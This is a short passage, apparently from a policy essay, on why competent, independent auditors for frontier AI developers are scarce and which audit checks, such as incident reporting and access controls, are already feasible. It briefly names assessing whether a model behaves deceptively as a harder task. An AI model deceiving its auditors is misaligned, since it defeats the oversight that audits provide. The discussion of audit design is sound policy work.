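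Auditors who are both competent and independent are harder to find for frontier AI developers than for financial accounts, because accounting skills are common outside the companies being audited. An accountant can learn to audit a steelworks without having run one, but many of the people who best understand how to train and test frontier models learned it at a frontier developer, have friends there or could earn much more by joining one. Excluding all of these people would leave few competent auditors, but few auditors would be independent if all of them were allowed.

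These problems affect some parts of an audit much more than others. An ordinary auditor working with a security specialist could already check whether a developer reported an incident within 72 hours, whether former employees still had access to its models, and whether it ran the tests it committed to in its framework. Only the harder judgements about what a model can do and whether it behaves deceptively have to wait for better methods and more people who can use them.
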